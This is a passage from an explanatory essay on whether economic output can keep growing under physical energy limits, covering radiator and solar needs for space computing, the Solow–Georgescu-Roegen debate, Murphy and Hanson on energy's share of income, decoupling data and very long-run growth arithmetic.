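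A computer in space also has to radiate its heat. At 27°C, an ideal flat radiator gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. It would also need about 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels at 20% efficiency. Moving all of today's data centres into space would therefore require around 200 square kilometres of panels and 60 square kilometres of radiators, which is far more than anything people have put in orbit but would take up very little of the space available.

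Running the computers colder would reduce Landauer's minimum, which is proportional to temperature, but it would also require larger radiators. Radiated heat is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so cooling from 300 kelvins to 30 would cut the heat radiated per square metre to a ten-thousandth. Near the theoretical limit, each bit would produce a tenth of the heat, so the same computing would need 1,000 times the radiator area, and a civilisation would have to choose between saving energy and saving material.

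Physical production is harder to move than research, since people on Earth want houses and food there. Balbi and Lingam suggest that energy-intensive work could move to lifeless planets or moons. They say that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, and that a chemical rocket would need about as long to reach the nearest stars. Sending machines around the solar system is much quicker, and machines do not need a habitable planet.

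Even the solar system would not support exponential growth for very long. Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would equal the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years. Fremlin thought that settling the other planets would allow at most 200 more years of population growth. But if energy use rose to a higher level and stopped there, the Sun could supply a vast number of minds for billions of years.

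## Whether a limit on energy is a limit on economic value

Thermodynamics limits how much energy people can use on Earth, but no law of physics fixes the dollar value of the goods and services that a given amount of energy can provide. In 2026 the world gets about $1.27 of output from each kilowatt-hour ($222.8 trillion divided by a year's energy use at 20 terawatts). If energy use stops growing, output can keep growing only as long as that figure rises.

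Since 1972, when *The Limits to Growth* explored the world's future with a computer model, economists and their critics have argued about how far economic value can rise. In most runs of the model, the world economy collapsed before 2100. It shrank even with twice the resources, aggressive recycling and strict pollution controls. The economist Robert Solow later said that he had been "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth* (Couix 2019, *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*). He then set out to learn what economic theory implied about resources that run out.

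### The economy as a physical process

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen took the side of the report. He thought the whole economy turns concentrated energy and useful materials into waste, as a steam engine turns coal into lukewarm heat that cannot pull another train. Physics also limits how efficient an engine can be. If it takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₀, the largest share it can turn into motion is:

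1 − T₀/T₁

An engine using steam at 800 kelvins in surroundings at 300 can turn at most 62.5% of the heat into work, however good the engineers are. Georgescu-Roegen concluded that technical progress must have a similar limit. In his view, machines and workers only transform materials, so adding more machines or workers can reduce waste but cannot replace the materials.

His former student Herman Daly illustrated the point with a cook who makes a cake a thousand times bigger from the same flour and eggs by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. Daly thought Solow's equations allowed this.

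The cake example is a good argument that output can't weigh more than its ingredients, but people don't pay for cakes by weight alone. Similarly, the limit on engines restricts how much motion a unit of heat can produce, not how much that motion is worth. Georgescu-Roegen said that useful energy and matter are necessary for value but not sufficient, since a poisonous mushroom contains both and is worth nothing. As Couix notes, he never worked out how much value a given amount of either could yield. Robert Ayres, another ecological economist, denied that there is a finite limit to the services a given material can provide, because people can reuse, repair and recycle it.

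### What Solow and Stiglitz assumed

Solow and Joseph Stiglitz built their models in 1974 around the equation:

Y = K^a E^b L^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and E is the flow of a natural resource such as oil. In a competitive market, a, b and c are also the inputs' shares of income. Output is zero without the resource, but output per unit of the resource is (K/E)^a (L/E)^c, which grows without limit as people add capital and use less of the resource.

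Solow showed that a constant population could maintain its consumption forever from a finite stock if capital's share of income, a, is greater than energy's share, b. This condition is easy to meet because capital receives about a third of income and energy perhaps 5% to 10%. Stiglitz added technical progress at a rate g and found that income per person could hold steady as long as population grows more slowly than g/b. With g at 1% and b at 5%, the population could grow by almost 20% a year.

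This result comes from the equation, which Solow chose because it puts no upper limit on output per unit of resource. With such a limit, a finite stock could produce only a finite amount of output. *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* (Fix, 2020) quotes his often-repeated remark that the world can, in effect, get along without natural resources, which begins with the condition "If it is very easy to substitute". In a later article in the magazine *Resources*, Solow again made sustainability depend on society replacing what it uses up with something else.

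When Daly revived the criticism in 1997, Stiglitz (1997) replied in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody took their infinite horizon seriously. Over that period, he argued, better machines can save resources even though it takes resources to build them. His examples were drinks cans, which contained far less aluminium than they had a few years earlier, and pocket calculators, which did the work of many pounds of older machinery. He also pointed out that economists measure output by the value of its services. Daly's supporters objected that nobody had mentioned a 50-year horizon before. Couix finds that neither side proved its case.

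A cap on energy use restricts an economy less than a shrinking stock of oil does, because sunlight will keep arriving at the same rate. Solow wrote in 2009 that, for the very long run, it was more realistic to think about switching to a renewable source than about stretching out an exhaustible one.

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, goes further and argues that ideas create resources. Oil was of little use until people learned to refine and burn it. He notes that experts have often expected it to run out. In 1885 Pennsylvania's state geologist thought young men would live to see the end of oil, and in 1909 the US Geological Survey expected American production to stop in the 1930s. These forecasts failed because people found more oil and better ways to extract it. But finding new reserves can't change the heat limit, which depends on the Earth's surface area and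 temperature. Crawford's argument better supports the view that people will find more valuable uses for the same energy.

### Energy's share of spending

Tom Murphy, the physicist who calculated when growing energy use would boil the oceans, thinks a fixed energy supply would eventually stop economic growth too. In *Limits to economic growth*, he supposes that half of the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, while total output continues to grow tenfold every century. The physical part would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would be almost free, although nobody could live without them. One person could then buy all of them and raise the price. Murphy concludes that their share must eventually stop falling, and that the rest of the economy must then stop growing. In *Scientific American*, he uses 5% of GDP as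 an example of where energy's share might settle.

Murphy put the argument to an economics professor at a dinner, which he recreated in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*. The professor eventually accepted that energy's share of the economy could not fall below 1%. Murphy replied that any attempt to expand the other 99% would raise energy prices in proportion and cause inflation.

The economist Robin Hanson shows in *Murphy on Growth Limits* that this last step is wrong. Let E be energy, N everything else and s energy's share of income:

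Y = E^s N^(1−s)

In this equation energy's share is always s. If s is 10% and N doubles while E stays fixed, output rises by 87%. Energy becomes twice as expensive relative to other things, but people have as much of it as before and twice as much of everything else. Real output therefore grows without a fall in energy's share.

Cornering the market would also be much harder than Murphy suggests. The current price reflects what people will pay for a little more energy, and they would pay far more to avoid having none. As somebody bought up the supply, the price of the remainder would rise steeply. The same is already true of food. The American government spends more each year than the world's farm output is worth, but it could not buy the entire harvest at today's prices.

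Murphy has a better case if energy is hard to replace. Hanson's equation sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1. Below 1, the ceiling formula for research applies here too, with energy as the fixed input. However large N becomes, output cannot exceed:

maximum Y = E/s^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of today's output, if energy use rises tenfold and then stops.

| Elasticity σ | Energy starts at 5% of income | Energy starts at 10% of income |
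|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 11,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

As output approaches the ceiling, energy's share of income rises towards 100%. If energy became the bottleneck, people would spend a growing share of their money on it, which is the opposite of the almost free energy that Murphy finds absurd.

Nobody knows what the elasticity would be in a world so different from ours. Solow and Stiglitz cited estimates above 1 for the elasticity between capital and natural resources, but Stiglitz conceded that it might fall as resources became scarcer. Those estimates also come from a period when people were using more resources every year.

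### Counting a better dessert

The professor at Murphy's dinner also argued that chefs will keep inventing more beautiful and delicious dishes from the same ingredients, and that people will value them more. Murphy doubted that everyone would value the improvements, and gave the example of a colleague who ate his tuna sandwich without spreading the tuna because "it all goes in the same place". Hanson replies that the average gain still grows exponentially if even a fixed share of people keep gaining exponentially.

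Whether the better dessert counts as growth depends on how statisticians measure prices. They calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they have to decide how much of any price change reflects a change in quality. Suppose a restaurant sells a plain dessert for $10 and a decorated one for $11. If its customers switch to the decorated one, statisticians can treat the extra dollar as payment for higher quality and record 10% growth. If the restaurant decorates every dessert and still charges $10, they will record no growth unless they estimate what the decoration is worth.

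Price indices can therefore miss real gains. An LED produces about ten times as much light per watt as an incandescent bulb, but an index of lamp prices will miss most of this improvement, which an index of the price of light would include.

Indices can also record gains that nobody enjoys. Suppose each spring's new dresses cost $100 and fall to $60 by autumn, when they have gone out of fashion. An index that follows each dress through its own season shows prices falling by 40% a year. If people spend the same amount every year, real output of dresses appears to grow by 67% a year forever, though the new dresses are no better than the old ones. Statistical offices try to correct for this problem, but it shows that measured value can grow without limit even if people live no better.

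Comparisons of output over long periods are the least certain. Growth of 1% a year for 500 years makes output 145 times as large, but statisticians reach that figure by linking 500 comparisons between neighbouring years. Nobody chooses between the goods of the first year and those of the last. Someone from the last year might refuse to go back for any amount of money, or might find that most of the improvements hardly mattered.

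### Energy and materials per dollar

Economists call it decoupling when output grows faster than resource use. Decoupling is relative if resource use still rises, but more slowly than output, and absolute if resource use stays flat or falls. Under a permanent cap on energy use, output could keep growing only with absolute decoupling.

So far the world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling. Murphy finds that in data up to around 2020, energy use per dollar of output fell by about 1.1% a year, as output grew by roughly 3% a year and energy use by 2%. The International Energy Agency's figures for 2024 are similar, with world energy demand growing by 2.2% and output by 3.2%.

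Material use has decoupled less from economic output. By the United Nations' count, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of metals, minerals, fuels and plant matter in 1970 and about 106 billion in 2024, an increase of 2.3% a year. World output grew by about 3% a year, so material use per dollar fell by less than 1% a year.

Some rich countries have reduced their energy use while their economies grew, partly by importing goods they used to make. Murphy cites a careful study of Switzerland, which found that much of the apparent decoupling came from industry moving abroad. The world as a whole cannot reduce its energy use this way.

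The global record has no example of the whole world keeping total energy use constant while its economy grew. This does not show that absolute decoupling is impossible, because energy has been cheap and nobody has had to limit total use. But some of the past improvement in value per unit of energy cannot continue. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. At 1.1% a year, a threefold improvement takes a century. After that, further gains would have to come mainly from people buying different or better things.

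### Ten times today's energy

Suppose energy use rises to ten times today's level, or 200 terawatts, within a century and then stays there. The waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.3 degrees, including feedbacks. Suppose also that the value people get from each unit of energy rises by 1% or 2% a year, starting now. The last column assumes a population of ten billion, and all amounts are in today's dollars.

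| Yearly rise in value per unit of energy | Years | Output as a multiple of today's | Output per kilowatt-hour | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 27 | $3.40 | $600,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 1,400 | $184 | $32 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 210,000 | $27,000 | $4.7 billion |
| 2% | 100 | 72 | $9.20 | $1.6 million |
| 2% | 500 | 200,000 | $25,000 | $4.4 billion |
| 2% | 1,000 | 4 billion | $506 million | $89 trillion |

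The results for the first century are easy to imagine, because some people already live on $600,000 or $1.6 million a year. A few spend $32 million, though much of that goes on things that cannot become common, such as famous paintings, beachfront land and other people's labour. No one's way of life could show what more than $4 billion a year means. In the last row, each person would have two fifths of today's world output every year, and the energy in one day's food would have to correspond to more than $1 billion of output.

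Adding more minds could raise output figures further than making people richer could. If computers were as efficient as brains, ten times today's energy could power ten trillion minds. If each mind produced as much as the average person does now, output would be about 1,200 times today's. Somebody, perhaps the minds themselves, would have to want that output.

### Fiftyfold, a millionfold and without end

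With ten times the energy, a fiftyfold increase in output would require each unit of energy to produce five times as much value. More efficient machines might triple that value, and better products and a shift towards services would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.7. If value per unit of energy grew by 1% a year, the fivefold rise would take about 160 years. If Shulman's 56 billion people used 10 kilowatts each, total energy use would be 28 times today's, and value per unit would have to rise by only about 80% for the same increase in output.

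Energy could still prevent a fiftyfold rise in output if it were very hard to replace, as in the table's row for an elasticity of 0.3. Murphy also sketches a future in which activities that use few physical resources never exceed 75% of the economy. If they make up half of the economy when physical growth stops, output can only double after that, so ten times the energy would give about 20 times the output. But Murphy calls the 75% limit arbitrary, and a 90% limit would allow 50 times the output.

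A millionfold increase in output would need 100,000 times as much value from each unit of energy. That would take about 580 years if value per unit of energy grew 2% a year, or almost 1,160 years at 1%. Efficient machines could supply only a tiny part of this gain. Even with the ten trillion minds, each would have to produce 800 times as much as a person does today. This would not break any law of physics, but neither Solow's equation nor the historical record is good evidence that it could happen, since both would have to be extrapolated far beyond any observed conditions.

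Holden Karnofsky calculated growth over a longer period. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. People could not reach most of those atoms within 8,200 years, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Some readers objected that better experiences need not use more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds by imagining a second of bliss worth as much as a year of today's world output, and then a whole year of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living that year, 2% growth would reach the same total value after about 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better. Karnofsky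 does not call this a proof, and he assumes that growth means more of whatever is valuable about output, not just a larger number in the statistics.

Physics sets no maximum dollar value for an atom, so the comparison mainly shows how large the numbers become. Hanson's reason for doubt is more direct, because it concerns what people could want. If the enjoyment from virtual worlds improved by 4% a year, it would rise a billionfold in 529 years. A person should then be willing to give up half the enjoyment of today's best design for a one in two billion chance of having the design from 529 years later. Hanson doubts that people could care that much about any improvement.

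Output could grow faster than satisfaction, though. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, a billionfold rise in income adds only about 30 times that amount. This makes very large output figures easier to accept but less impressive.

A lower growth rate only postpones Karnofsky's problem. At 0.1% a year, output reaches the same multiple after about 160,000 years, a small part of the billion years that Shulman thought humanity might have on Earth. Growth that keeps slowing could last much longer. In his account of the dinner, Murphy conceded that the quality of life might improve for thousands of years on a fixed supply of energy, though he doubted it would improve by 2% a year.
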